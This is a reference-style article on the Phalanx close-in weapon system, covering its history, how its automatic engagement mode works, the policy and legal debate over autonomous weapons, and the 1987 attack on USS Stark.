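# The Phalanx and other shipboard close-in weapon systems as early precedents for automatic engagement

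## The Phalanx gun and its automatic mode

The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20 mm gun that defends warships against missiles and aircraft at very short range. It is a close-in weapon system (CIWS, pronounced "sea-whiz"), one of the short-range gun and missile mounts that form a ship's last defence. General Dynamics designed the Phalanx in the United States, Raytheon makes it today, and it has been in service since 1980. In automatic mode, the gun finds an incoming missile, selects it as a target and fires without a further human decision. Writers on both sides of the argument over autonomous weapons therefore cite the Phalanx as a precedent. How relevant it is as a precedent depends on what the machine does and what its crew still decides.

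### Why navies wanted an automatic gun

On 21 October 1967 Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat off Port Said with Soviet-built Styx missiles. Until then, according to a technical essay by a former US sailor on the reference site NavWeaps, fleets had designed their air defences to destroy crewed aircraft. A cruise missile was smaller and flew lower, warships had no defence against it, and a small country could buy and operate it. Later missiles were harder to detect because they skimmed the sea. A missile a few metres above the waves stays below the radar horizon until it is close, and echoes from the water clutter the radar picture around it.

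The US Navy worked on both a short-range defensive missile and a gun. A missile flying at 600 mph crosses the last nautical mile in about seven seconds, and in that time the gun's crew or its machinery must find the missile, aim ahead of it, fire, and correct the aim. In January 1973 the Navy installed two modified Army 20 mm guns on USS Coontz. A gunner aimed one by hand through a sight that computed the lead, while a shipmate gave him the range over a sound-powered telephone. A radar fire-control system aimed the other. According to the NavWeaps data page on the gun, the Navy concluded that neither was an effective anti-aircraft weapon and replaced them around 1977. This is weak evidence against human gunners, since the radar-aimed gun was also judged ineffective. It does suggest that the Navy already had a suitable gun, because the Phalanx uses a close relative of the same six-barrelled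 weapon. General Dynamics put that gun on a single mount with the search radar, the tracking radar and the computer.

### From prototype to Block 1B

The Navy tested a prototype Phalanx aboard USS King in 1973 and found that its performance and reliability both needed work. In 1975 it put another prototype on the hulk of the destroyer Alfred A. Cunningham and fired several kinds of missile at the ship. The gun destroyed all of them before they hit. In the operational test aboard USS Bigelow in 1977, the system picked out small, missile-like targets against a background of nearby islands under heavy jamming, and it exceeded the Navy's maintenance and reliability requirements. Production began in 1978 with orders for 23 American and 14 foreign systems, and the carrier USS Coral Sea received the first production guns in 1980.

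Those reliability results did not fully carry over to the fleet. NavWeaps describes the gun as "somewhat notorious" for maintenance problems and cites Navy figures for fiscal years 1997 to 1999 that put its availability between 72 and 81 percent, so a ship could expect its last defence to be out of order roughly one day in four or five.

The US Navy calls the successive versions Blocks. Block 0, the original, fired 3,000 rounds a minute from a magazine of about 990. After Exocet missiles hit British ships in the Falklands War of 1982, the US Navy spent a year testing the gun against realistic targets, some with live warheads, aboard the old destroyer Stoddard. Block 1 incorporated the lessons and first went to sea on USS Wisconsin in 1988. It carried 1,550 rounds and a search radar that could detect diving missiles, and a later modification raised the rate of fire to 4,500 rounds a minute.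 Block 1A added a faster computer to handle manoeuvring targets.

Block 1B arrived on USS Underwood in 1999, according to the U.S. Navy's official fact file *MK 15* (2021). It added an infrared camera and longer barrels. The camera lets the gun engage small boats, helicopters and other slow aircraft, with an operator looking at the picture to identify the threat. Automatic engagement remained limited to missiles and fast aircraft, as it had been from the start.

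### One engagement, step by step

When a missile comes over the horizon and the mount is loaded and in automatic mode, the search radar picks the missile up at about 10 nautical miles. This radar, the upper of the mount's two antennas, turns 90 times a minute, so it sweeps past the missile every two-thirds of a second. It gives the computer the missile's bearing, range, speed, heading and altitude.

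The computer then evaluates the threat. The Navy's fact file lists evaluation among the gun's functions without giving the criteria, but the essay on NavWeaps sets out three tests:

- The contact must be closing. The computer discards anything whose range from the ship is increasing.
- It must be able to hit the ship. If the contact is not heading straight in, the computer works out from its heading and speed whether it could still turn and strike.
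- Its speed must fall between a minimum and a maximum. The operator can adjust both limits by hand.

None of the tests checks whether the contact is friendly. Military aircraft carry transponders that answer a coded radio challenge, a system known as identification friend or foe (IFF), but the Phalanx does not recognise the signal. A slow helicopter may not qualify as a target because it falls below the minimum speed, but a friendly jet flying low and fast towards the ship can pass every test. Its safety depends on the people who set the limits, choose the mode and keep friendly aircraft away from the gun.

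Contacts that pass go into a queue of up to six, in order of priority. When the most urgent one is about 4.5 nautical miles away, the mount turns to face it and the lower antenna, the tracking radar, takes over. This radar covers a much smaller patch of sky with much greater precision. A Block 1B mount turns at about 115 degrees a second, so the turn takes little time.

The computer then waits until the chance of a hit is highest, and the gun opens fire at about 1 nautical mile. Both NavWeaps accounts instead give a distance of about 2 nautical miles, and a U.S. Department of Defense fact sheet lists the gun's range only as "Classified". The shorter figure fits the ballistics better. Rounds leave the barrels at 1,113 metres a second. Without air resistance, a round fired at a 600 mph missile 1 nautical mile away would meet it 1.3 seconds later at about 1,490 metres, which is the maximum effective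 range that NavWeaps lists for the gun. A round fired at 2 nautical miles would meet the missile at roughly twice that distance. Heavier ammunition has since extended the range, which may account for part of the difference between the published figures.

While the gun fires, the tracking radar follows both the missile and the outgoing rounds. The computer measures how far the rounds are passing from the target and moves the barrels to close the gap, a method engineers call closed-loop spotting. At the higher rate of fire, about a hundred rounds are in the air before the first one arrives, so waiting for misses before correcting the aim would waste much of the system's time.

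The rounds are dense metal darts with no explosive. They either set off the missile's warhead or tear its airframe so that the airflow breaks it up. In the kill assessment, the computer counts the target as destroyed if it vanishes from the radar or if its speed and direction change abruptly as it comes apart. The gun then ceases fire or turns to the next threat, while the search radar keeps operating. A full magazine lasts about 20 seconds of continuous fire.

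### Standby, manual and automatic

Sailors control the gun from a panel in the combat information centre, where the crew runs the warship's sensors and weapons. A second panel near the mount is for checks and maintenance. The setting on the control panel determines which decisions the crew still makes.

In **standby mode** the system has power but is not ready to engage. People make every decision, including whether to take the gun out of standby. Until someone does, the gun will not fire, even if a missile reaches the ship.

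In **manual mode** the machine still searches, evaluates and tracks. When it has identified a threat and has a good shot, it displays a recommendation to fire, and the operator decides whether to shoot at the target the computer has selected.

In automatic mode, the computer itself selects the target, opens fire, assesses the result and stops firing. The crew decides beforehand whether to use this mode, whether to load the gun, and where to set the speed limits. During an engagement, the operator's only control is a manual override that breaks off the attack on a target. Software and mechanical stops keep the gun from shooting into its own ship, but not from hitting a neighbouring one.

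Crews have not treated automatic mode as the obvious setting. USS Stark's Phalanx was in standby when two Iraqi missiles hit the ship in May 1987. Its commander, Captain Brindel, said at a press conference afterwards that the ship normally kept the gun in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile (Los Angeles Times, *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*). The gun's target tests cannot distinguish friendly aircraft from hostile ones, so automatic mode is safe only when nothing friendly is likely to approach fast and low, which a ship on patrol near busy air routes cannot count on.

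### How much time a person has

The case for automatic mode rests on how little time there is to respond to an incoming missile. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article for the Navy's Dahlgren weapons laboratory, describes these systems as built for "automated responses that exceed human reaction times". The table gives the time to impact from each stage of the engagement for missiles travelling at 600 mph (about 268 metres a second) and Mach 2 (about 680 metres a second).

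| Stage | Distance (nautical miles) | 600 mph | Mach 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search radar detects the missile | 10 | 69 seconds | 27 seconds |
| Hand-over to the tracking radar | 4.5 | 31 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Gun opens fire, longer published figure | 2 | 14 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Gun opens fire, shorter published figure | 1 | 7 seconds | 3 seconds |

An operator in manual mode has to notice the recommendation, accept it and press a button. If that takes two seconds and the recommendation comes when the missile is one nautical mile away, the slower missile is then about 1,300 metres away and almost five seconds from impact. The gun has lost some of its best firing time but can still stop the missile. The Mach 2 missile is under 500 metres away and will arrive in 0.7 seconds. Even a hit at that distance may not save the ship, because the wreckage keeps moving towards it. In 1983 the Phalanx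 on USS Antrim shot down a target drone in an exercise, and debris bounced off the sea into the ship, started a fire and killed a civilian instructor.

Allowing two seconds favours manual mode, since it leaves no time for doubt. An operator who wants to confirm whether the contact is a friendly aircraft has to check another display or ask a colleague, and the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons when the captain is elsewhere, may want to be consulted. Physical tasks take longer still. In response to a records request, the U.S. Navy (2018) pointed to its investigation of the Stark attack, which records that in the last minutes before impact a sailor needed about 45 seconds to arm the launchers for chaff, the clouds of radar-reflecting strips that mislead a missile. The task required a trip outside the combat information centre, so the timing does not measure how fast people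 decide, but it shows that an ordinary shipboard action can easily take longer than the 31 seconds a subsonic missile takes from hand-over to impact.

Manual mode can work against a subsonic missile if an operator is at the panel and ready to accept the machine's recommendation almost as soon as it appears. Against a supersonic missile it hardly works at all. In both cases, the operator has no time for a considered judgement about the target once the gun has a shot. But the table covers only the final stage of an attack. The ship's long-range radar, or another ship's, may have tracked the aircraft that launched the missile for many minutes, giving the crew time to weigh the danger and choose the mode. With a weapon this fast, the crew exercises most of the control that matters during those minutes.

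### Goalkeeper and other systems

The Netherlands faced the same problem and built a similar weapon. The Dutch firm Hollandse Signaalapparaten, now Thales Nederland, began work on the Goalkeeper in 1975 and demonstrated a prototype to the Dutch navy in 1979. Some accounts say it entered service that year, and others say 1980. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2012) says only that the British navy adopted it "in the 1980s".

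The Goalkeeper uses the seven-barrelled 30 mm cannon of the American A-10 attack aircraft. It fires 4,200 rounds a minute, each heavier than the Phalanx's, and the installation weighs 9.9 tonnes against about 6 for the Phalanx. Its search radar handles up to 18 contacts, and its tracking radar works in two frequency bands at once, which helps it track a low target despite clutter from the sea. Once a crew has activated it, the Goalkeeper runs the entire sequence from detection to destruction and selects its own next target. The sequence reportedly takes 5.5 seconds against a sea-skimming missile flying at Mach 2. The gun opens fire when the missile is 1,500 metres away and destroys it at 300 metres, so the firing itself would last less than two seconds.

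Unlike the Phalanx, the Goalkeeper can use IFF to rule out friendly aircraft. A fully automatic gun can therefore include such a check, and the Phalanx's designers chose to leave it out. The Goalkeeper is also usually described as performing every function from search to kill assessment autonomously, which casts doubt on the claim by the U.S. Navy and the Phalanx's American maker that the Phalanx is the only CIWS in service that does so.

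The Goalkeeper's users have included the Netherlands, Belgium, Chile, Peru, Portugal, Qatar and South Korea. In 2016, Thales began delivering a modernised version with new cameras and computers. Britain put Goalkeepers on aircraft carriers, amphibious ships and frigates, then gradually replaced them with the lighter Phalanx. Other guns of the same class include the Russian AK-630, the Chinese Type 730, the Italian DARDO and the Spanish Meroka.

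### The Phalanx in late 2026

The Phalanx remains the most widely deployed weapon of its kind. General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems' *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System (CIWS)* (2024), the gun maker's brochure, gives a total of more than 850 systems for 24 nations, while NavWeaps had put the figure at about 900 by 2007. The US Navy has upgraded all of its guns to Block 1B, and Kunstmann calls the system the fleet's standard point defence. SeaRAM uses the Phalanx sensors and mount with a launcher for short-range missiles, which reach farther than the gun's 20 mm rounds. A land version has fired at rockets and mortar bombs over bases in Iraq since 2005, using ammunition that self-destructs in the air so that it does not fall on people below.

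The US Navy still uses the Phalanx in combat. On 30 January 2024, a cruise missile that Houthi forces had fired from Yemen came within a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely in the Red Sea, less than seven seconds from impact for a subsonic missile, before the ship's Phalanx shot it down. The ship's other defences had either missed it or not engaged it.

Britain has begun replacing the gun with newer weapons. The Royal Navy was still buying it in 2012, when it ordered five more at about $12 million each, and now has up to 41, which it rotates between active ships and ships in refit. Allison (2026), in *Britain urged to stockpile Phalanx guns for merchant ships*, reports a proposal by William Freer of the Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank, to keep the replaced guns in reserve so that crews could bolt them onto requisitioned merchant ships in a crisis. Freer points to the container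 ship Atlantic Conveyor, which went to the Falklands in 1982 without defensive weapons of its own and lost 12 men to two Exocet missiles. The Phalanx suits the idea because it needs only a clear circle of deck 18 feet across, electrical power, sea water for cooling and a signal giving the ship's heading.

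## What the Phalanx is said to show about autonomous weapons

So many countries rely on the Phalanx that letting a machine choose what to shoot at is an established military practice. People who debate autonomous weapons draw conflicting lessons from it. Some see it as proof that a navy can let a machine select targets and still act lawfully and keep control. Others hold that navies accepted it only because it defends its own ship against missiles and aircraft over open water. Critics think it set a bad example by getting militaries used to supervisors who have no real chance to intervene.

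### Automatic fire as settled practice

The clearest official support for automatic engagement is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Department of Defense replaced it with a revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It expressly includes weapons that an operator can override, so it covers the Phalanx in automatic mode.

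The directive regulates these weapons without banning them. Before 2023, the Department of Defense allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons to select and engage targets for the static defence of crewed installations and for the "onboard defense of manned platforms", which is what the Phalanx does for a warship. The weapons had to be used against "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks too fast or too numerous for people to deal with one target at a time. The 2023 version calls such weapons operator-supervised.

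One argument for accepting automatic fire is that people remain responsible for it. Engineers test the gun against the missiles it will face, officers decide when to load it and put it in automatic mode, and an operator can break off an attack. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that because people always make the decisions leading up to a weapon's use, "a chain of responsibility is always present". If so, a captain who switches the gun to automatic is responsible for what it does, much as a captain who lays a minefield is responsible for the mines. Another argument is speed. If a navy required a human decision for every shot, a fast missile would often hit the ship before the gun fired.

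Anyone who believes that machines should never select targets has to either explain why using the Phalanx is wrong or make an exception for it. The example is much less useful for deciding which other weapons deserve an exception. The Phalanx's long acceptance is also weaker evidence of legality than it appears, because lawyers have little reason to object to a gun that destroys missiles over empty water.

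Automatic engagement still raises a legal difficulty, because the law of armed conflict requires an attacker to verify that a target is a military one. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, argues that this duty applies to the actual person or object under attack, so it "cannot be discharged in full" when someone activates the weapon. On this view, the captain cannot complete the verification by choosing automatic mode. Part of it happens during the engagement, when the Phalanx's computer checks the contact's speed and course. That check is probably good enough against a missile, since very little else flies low and fast straight at a warship, but friendly jets sometimes do, and the gun cannot recognise them.

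### Acceptance within limits

The Pentagon's permission also supports the narrower conclusion that the department was willing to do without a human decision for each shot only in a few circumstances. The permission covered only "local defense" of places and vehicles with people in them against urgent or massed attacks, and it excluded "selecting humans as targets". Senior officials had to review most other autonomous weapons.

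The International Committee of the Red Cross bases its position on similar limits. In 2021 it recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed restricting the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and use near civilians, and requiring effective human supervision. A Phalanx on a warship far from other traffic comes close to meeting all of these conditions, though the effectiveness of its supervision is doubtful. The Committee can therefore call for new law without requiring navies to give up such guns.

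Human Rights Watch has been more suspicious. Its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, discussed the Phalanx as an automatic defence system and treated such systems as a step towards the fully autonomous weapons it wanted states to ban. The group's 2023 *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* acknowledged that the Pentagon was serious about having rules, but called the new directive "an inadequate response" to the ethical and legal dangers.

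The Navy never extended automatic engagement to the small boats and helicopters that Block 1B can fire at, which is good evidence that the limits mattered. These targets are slower than missiles, so operators have more time to identify them, and they are much more likely to be harmless.

The exemption has since widened, however. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 directive also exempts from senior review operator-supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles, provided, as before, that they fire at equipment and not at people. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told the outlet that this made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. The original exemption, made ten years earlier, could be justified as protecting the lives of sailors or soldiers, but the department has now extended it to the defence of machines.

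More changes may follow. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgement over the use of force. Because the directive is departmental policy, the department can change its limits without a treaty or a vote in Congress.

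### Supervision in name only

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of air defence systems, international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that militaries automated these systems one function at a time over several decades, with little public debate about what remained for the operator. Operators ended up approving or vetoing the machine's choices, often with too little time and too little understanding of how it had reached them. Because states kept calling this arrangement human control, it became the normal standard before diplomats began to discuss what the standard should be.

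Some writers accept the factual premise without sharing the conclusion. *Warfare (2026)*, a reference entry on lethal autonomous weapons, classifies the Phalanx as an "out-of-the-loop" system, which selects and engages targets without human intervention once someone has turned it on. People may be able to oversee it, but their ability to monitor and react "pales in comparison to the machine".

Common definitions of meaningful human control make it possible to check this more precisely. Hepworth and colleagues, drawing on earlier surveys, list four recurring requirements:

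- The operators have the training and information to make informed decisions.
- They can intervene effectively, with enough time to understand what is happening and decide.
- The weapon is predictable and reliable, and its makers have tested it extensively.
- Someone is accountable for it from design to disposal.

A navy can meet most of these conditions for the Phalanx through training, trials and a clear chain of command, but the requirement for time is harder to meet. In the few seconds after the gun opens fire, an operator has enough time to press a button but hardly enough to find out whether the computer has made a mistake. Anyone who still calls this meaningful control is leaving out the time requirement.

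Hepworth and colleagues propose a different standard, "meaningful human command". Under it, a commander sets the purpose and the bounds, and a subordinate, human or machine, acts within them. This standard suits the Phalanx well because the crew exercises most of its control before an attack, by choosing the mode and the speed limits. Bode and Watts could fairly answer that this replaces a standard because machines cannot meet it, which is the process they describe.

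The claim that air defence lowered the standard for other weapons is harder to establish. A gunner aiming by hand, as on USS Coontz in 1973, had to pick each target, while a Phalanx operator in automatic mode does not. But limited supervision aboard ships does not by itself show that the standard for other weapons fell as a result. Governments that want freedom to develop autonomous weapons have reasons to prefer a loose standard whether or not their ships carry a Phalanx.

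### Automatic or autonomous

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as an autonomous weapon. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) identify a standard definition, broadly shared by the Pentagon, the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch, that an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without human input at the time. By this definition, autonomous weapons have existed for decades, including missile interceptors and landmines. Hepworth and colleagues, by contrast, doubt that any military has yet successfully fielded a fully autonomous weapon, which excludes the Phalanx even though it has been at sea for more than 45 years.

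In 2017 Britain's defence ministry defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and said the country had no fully autonomous weapons. Royal Navy ships carried Phalanx guns at the time. Lundgren and Wood think the ministry chose such a strict definition so that it could make that statement. The ministry has since replaced the definition with a somewhat looser one.

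The Phalanx can reasonably be called merely automatic, because it applies a few fixed tests to radar measurements and cannot deal with a situation its designers did not foresee. But the boundary between automatic and autonomous is hard to draw. Lundgren and Wood quote the Red Cross's view that there is "no clear technical distinction between automated and autonomous systems", and they treat autonomy as a sliding scale.

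Whether the Phalanx is called automatic or autonomous matters to the debate over a ban. Campaigners who call it automatic can demand a ban on all autonomous weapons without proposing to remove it from warships, while a government that calls it autonomous can object that the same ban would leave its sailors defenceless.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but are fielded as semi-autonomous only because of military doctrine and policy. The Phalanx has always been able to operate either way, since turning its selector switch from manual to automatic removes the need for the operator's approval. It therefore counts as autonomous in both settings under a definition based on what a weapon can do, but only in the automatic setting under one based on how the crew uses it.

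Lundgren and Wood suggest describing a weapon by which functions it performs alone, whether it targets people or objects, whether it can move, and whether it learns. In these terms, the Phalanx targets objects, is fixed to a ship, and does not learn in the field. It can search for targets, select them, fire, and assess the result alone. This description is more informative than either label and makes it easier to see which later weapons resemble the Phalanx.

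### Existing defences in the UN talks

Diplomats in Geneva have had the same argument in a Group of Governmental Experts, which has been discussing lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under the UN convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. In a speech that the Government of the Netherlands published as *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the group's Dutch chair listed whether to include existing defensive systems among the controversial points.

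The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text*, a working draft dated 18 December 2025, left open whether the Phalanx is a LAWS. It described a LAWS as a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon can meet this definition even if a human sets its target parameters, so the crew's control over the Phalanx's speed limits would not exclude it. A weapon that can be used only to destroy objects can also meet the definition. The Phalanx would therefore qualify, but the draft also mentioned the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems".

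Even without an exclusion, the draft would probably have left the gun in service, because a short-range gun on a warship already satisfies much of what it called for. It called on states to limit the types of target, the duration and area of use, and the number of engagements, to keep the weapon within a defined perimeter, and to make sure that people could deactivate it in time.

In early September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Lundgren and Wood quote the definition as referring to systems capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". The Phalanx still appears to fall within it because it engages crewed aircraft as well as missiles, though the wording could exclude defensive weapons that fire only at missiles, which have nobody aboard.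 Lundgren and Wood add that falling debris can kill people even when a weapon fires only at objects, so the new wording may not narrow the category much.

The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that the convention's members agreed on 21 November 2026 to "elaborate" an international instrument over two years, after some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". The conference president, Julien Thoni, said the work should establish which weapons the law can forbid and which it can regulate. Campaign groups had wanted a clear commitment to a binding treaty.

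### From ship to shore

The US Army uses a land version of the Phalanx to protect bases, as part of a system called C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar). In the directive's terms, this is the static defence of a crewed installation. It shows what happens when the setting changes but the gun, the radars and the need for speed stay much the same.

At 4,500 rounds a minute, a two-second burst fires 150 rounds, and most of them miss. A warship fires solid metal darts, which fall into the water. Over a base, they would fall on soldiers or on the town outside the fence, so C-RAM fires explosive shells that destroy themselves in the air if they hit nothing. This reduces the danger, but fragments of the shells and the target still fall, and if one shell in a hundred failed to explode, a two-second burst would also drop one or two live shells on the ground.

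Self-destructing shells do not protect friendly aircraft, and many helicopters and drones fly near bases. A computer can tell a rocket or mortar bomb from a powered aircraft by its motion, because the rocket or bomb follows a ballistic path for most of its flight and the aircraft normally does not. Someone still has to coordinate the gun with local air traffic.

C-RAM is thus an example of automatic defence working on land, which counts against the idea that such weapons belong only at sea. It worked because engineers found a substitute for the empty water and because the targets were still munitions in flight. Objects on the ground are harder to identify. An incoming missile can be recognised by its speed and course, but a parked vehicle has to be recognised by its appearance. Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* gives the example of a mobile rocket launcher. Even if everyone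 agrees that launchers are lawful targets, it still has to be established whether the object a sensor has detected is a launcher or "an ice-cream van".

### Human targets and learned software

The precedent is weakest for weapons that select people. The lawfulness of attacking a person may depend on whether they are surrendering, wounded or a civilian, none of which can be determined from a target's speed and course. These questions do not arise with a missile. Lundgren and Wood likewise consider weapons that attack only objects less troubling, especially when nobody is inside the target. The Phalanx does not fit that description perfectly, because shooting down an aircraft can kill its pilot. But it selects the aircraft for what it is doing, and decades of such engagements provide almost no evidence about whether a machine could judge the status of a person on foot.

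Learned software raises a separate problem because its behaviour is harder to predict. An engineer can read the Phalanx's target tests and work out in advance which contacts will pass. A program that has learned to recognise targets from thousands of images has no such short list of rules, so its developers have to infer what it will do from trials. It may behave differently when the weather, the background or the enemy's camouflage differs from the examples. The Navy also relied on trials when it fired missiles at the hulk of the Alfred A. Cunningham, but trials of learned software would have to cover far more variety to justify the same confidence.

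This applies to software that stops learning before deployment. Lundgren and Wood argue that a weapon that kept learning in combat could almost certainly not pass legally required testing, because its behaviour might change after the tests. The GGE on LAWS draft similarly included a request that states prevent weapons from significantly changing their own mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning. The Phalanx does not support the case for such a weapon, because only people change its rules.

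CSIS argues for treating the software that links the steps from finding a target to striking it "as a weapon system in its own right". Such software could direct many weapons over a wide area, whereas a faulty Phalanx endangers only what is within a few miles of one ship. Automatic mode has always been tolerable partly because of that short reach.

### Where the evidence could decide

Better definitions would clear up some of this dispute, and some of it concerns values that no record of past engagements can settle. But two questions are factual. One is how much harm results from withholding automatic fire. If ships have been lost or damaged because the gun was waiting for a person, a rule requiring human approval would lead to sailors' deaths. The case for automatic fire is weaker if the crew could have stopped the attack in another way. The attack on USS Stark, whose Phalanx was in standby,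 is the obvious case to examine.

The other question is whether supervision prevents wrong shots. This requires operators to recognise an error and stop the gun in time. If they usually cannot, safety depends on the decisions people make before the shooting starts, and the override offers little more than reassurance. In 1991, the Phalanx on USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of chaff and hit the battleship USS Missouri, although Jarrett's crew was supposed to be in control of the gun.

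## USS Stark, 1987: the gun that was left in standby

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, killing 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx never fired because nobody had taken it out of standby mode, not because an operator had yet to approve a shot. If the gun would have stopped the missiles in automatic mode, the attack shows that withholding automatic fire can lead to deaths.

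### The attack

Stark was patrolling international waters during the Iran–Iraq War. In the previous nine months, Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 missions of the same kind and struck 40 ships, according to a May 1988 U.S. Naval Institute article. They had never attacked an American warship. In February, staff officers had told Stark's crew that a deliberate attack was unlikely but that indiscriminate attack was a significant danger.

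At about 20:00 an American radar plane reported an Iraqi Mirage F1 fighter heading towards Stark. Captain Glenn Brindel stopped in the combat information centre at about 20:15 and told the tactical action officer, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, to watch it closely. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's formal investigation, finished in June 1987, reconstructs what happened next. The Department of the Navy (2018) released it with many passages blacked out, so the distances given here for 20:58 and 21:07 come from the Naval Institute's article.

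| Local time | The Iraqi aircraft | Aboard Stark |
|---|---|---|
| 20:50 | Flying south over the Gulf | The Phalanx operator goes to the toilet. The senior fire-control technician has given permission, but neither man tells Moncrief. |
| 20:55 | Still approaching | Brindel, on the bridge, asks why the ship has no radar picture of the jet. A sailor changes the radar's range setting. |
| 20:58 | 70 nautical miles away | The radar picks up the jet. Brindel has just left for his cabin. |
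| 21:03 | 43 nautical miles away | A radar operator asks to send a radio warning. Moncrief answers, "No, wait." |
| 21:04 | Still approaching | The technician sends a sailor to fetch the Phalanx operator. |
| 21:05 | Turns towards Stark at 32.5 nautical miles | Nobody notices the turn. |
| 21:07 | Fires the first missile at 22.5 nautical miles | A lookout reports a bright light, which the crew takes for a surface vessel. Moncrief sees that the jet has turned and has an officer call Brindel, who does not answer. |
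| 21:08 | Fires the second missile | The crew sends two radio warnings. A sailor leaves to arm the chaff launchers. |
| 21:09 | Both missiles hit, 20 to 30 seconds apart | The lookout's shout of "missile inbound" reaches the bridge but not Moncrief. |

The first missile flew at about 600 mph and took roughly two and a half minutes to reach the ship. The crew's radar operators never reported it. Stark also carried a receiver that identified hostile radars from their signals, but its main operator had switched off the audible missile alarm, saying later that it went off too easily. Neither of the receiver's two operators saw a missile warning on the screen.

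The watch had decided early that the jet would fly past. The investigation found that the watch members organised themselves to collect data for the report they would have to file. They also thought the ship was at a lower state of readiness than Brindel did. The executive officer, the ship's second in command, came in on routine business five minutes before the missiles hit and did not ask what was happening. When Moncrief told an officer to take over the weapons control console, the executive officer was sitting at it and had to get up.

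### The state of the gun

Sharp's team found that the Phalanx was in standby throughout the attack and that nobody had brought it even to manual mode. Three days after the attack, Brindel had told the Los Angeles Times and other reporters that the crew was switching the gun from manual to automatic when the first missile struck. He also said he had been in the ship's command centre, but the investigation found that he was in his cabin until the first hit. He later told congressional investigators that he had been in his cabin, so his account of the switch was second-hand at best.

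The Naval Institute's article has a third version, in which the gun was off until Moncrief put it in standby at 21:08. Sharp's finding deserves the most weight, because his team held formal hearings and cross-examined the people involved. In all three versions, the gun was not ready to fire when the missiles arrived.

The gun had also intermittently failed one of its operability tests, and the fault was still there when Stark left port on the morning of the attack. Technicians later traced it to a badly connected wire in the circuit that measures the barrels' elevation. Brindel and the head of the ship's combat systems department knew about the failures but did not file the report that would have told the fleet. Brindel's reasons were that his combat systems officer had told him the gun would work in "Battle Short", a setting that keeps equipment running despite faults that would normally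 shut it down, and that a replacement for the suspected part was on order.

The crew had not fired the gun since 22 March, eight weeks earlier, so a calibration firing was overdue. Some of the crew wrongly believed they could fire it for training or calibration only in an approved gunnery area. Little of this was public in the first weeks. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Claims Stark Violated War Zone, Pentagon Says* (1987) quotes an official account from early June that described Stark as patrolling with "all weapons systems operational" without specifying whether the Phalanx was on.

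### The captain's reason for avoiding automatic

Brindel avoided automatic mode because of the risk to friendly aircraft. Under his rules, Iraqi aircraft counted as friendly, and he could fire on an aircraft only if it showed hostile intent. Summers (1987), a retired colonel, defended him in *Stark Tragedy* a week after the attack, arguing that Brindel would have been "derelict" to use automatic mode where friendly aircraft were common. Iraqi and Iranian pilots had often locked their radars on to American ships, and all had veered off when warned.

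Others thought the risk was avoidable. Unnamed industry sources in the Los Angeles Times article *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile* say that a crew could program the gun, in any mode, to look only for objects moving at rocket speed. That would protect helicopters and light aircraft but do little for jets, because a minimum speed high enough to exclude a low-flying fighter would also exclude an Exocet.

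The Navy Matters blog post *USS Stark Lessons* (2025) objects that a gun with a range of some 1,500 yards could not have hit a Mirage 15 or 20 miles away. This is a good argument for switching to automatic during those few minutes, when the gun would have endangered the Mirage only if the plane had come almost on top of the ship. It does not resolve Brindel's worry about leaving the gun in automatic for a whole patrol. The post also argues for doing that in a war zone, with manual mode only for verified friendly aircraft that have permission to approach, and it accepts the occasional loss of a friendly pilot. Such losses could have been heavy in the Gulf in 1987, because Iraqi aircraft flew over American warships every day, and any that came in low and fast would have been at risk.

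Brindel's reason explains why the gun was not in automatic, but not why it was in standby. In manual mode, the gun could have searched for missiles without the risk he described. He said manual was the ship's normal setting, but on the night of the attack the watch left the gun in standby.

### Reprimands

The Navy treated the attack as a failure of leadership and readiness. It blacked out all of Sharp's opinions in the released copy, but the Naval Institute's article quotes some from an unclassified version. Sharp wrote that Brindel "failed to provide combat-oriented leadership" and that the watch team's "anti-air warfare readiness had disintegrated". The rules of engagement stated, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack", and Sharp judged them sufficient for Stark to have warned the jet and defended itself before taking a hit.

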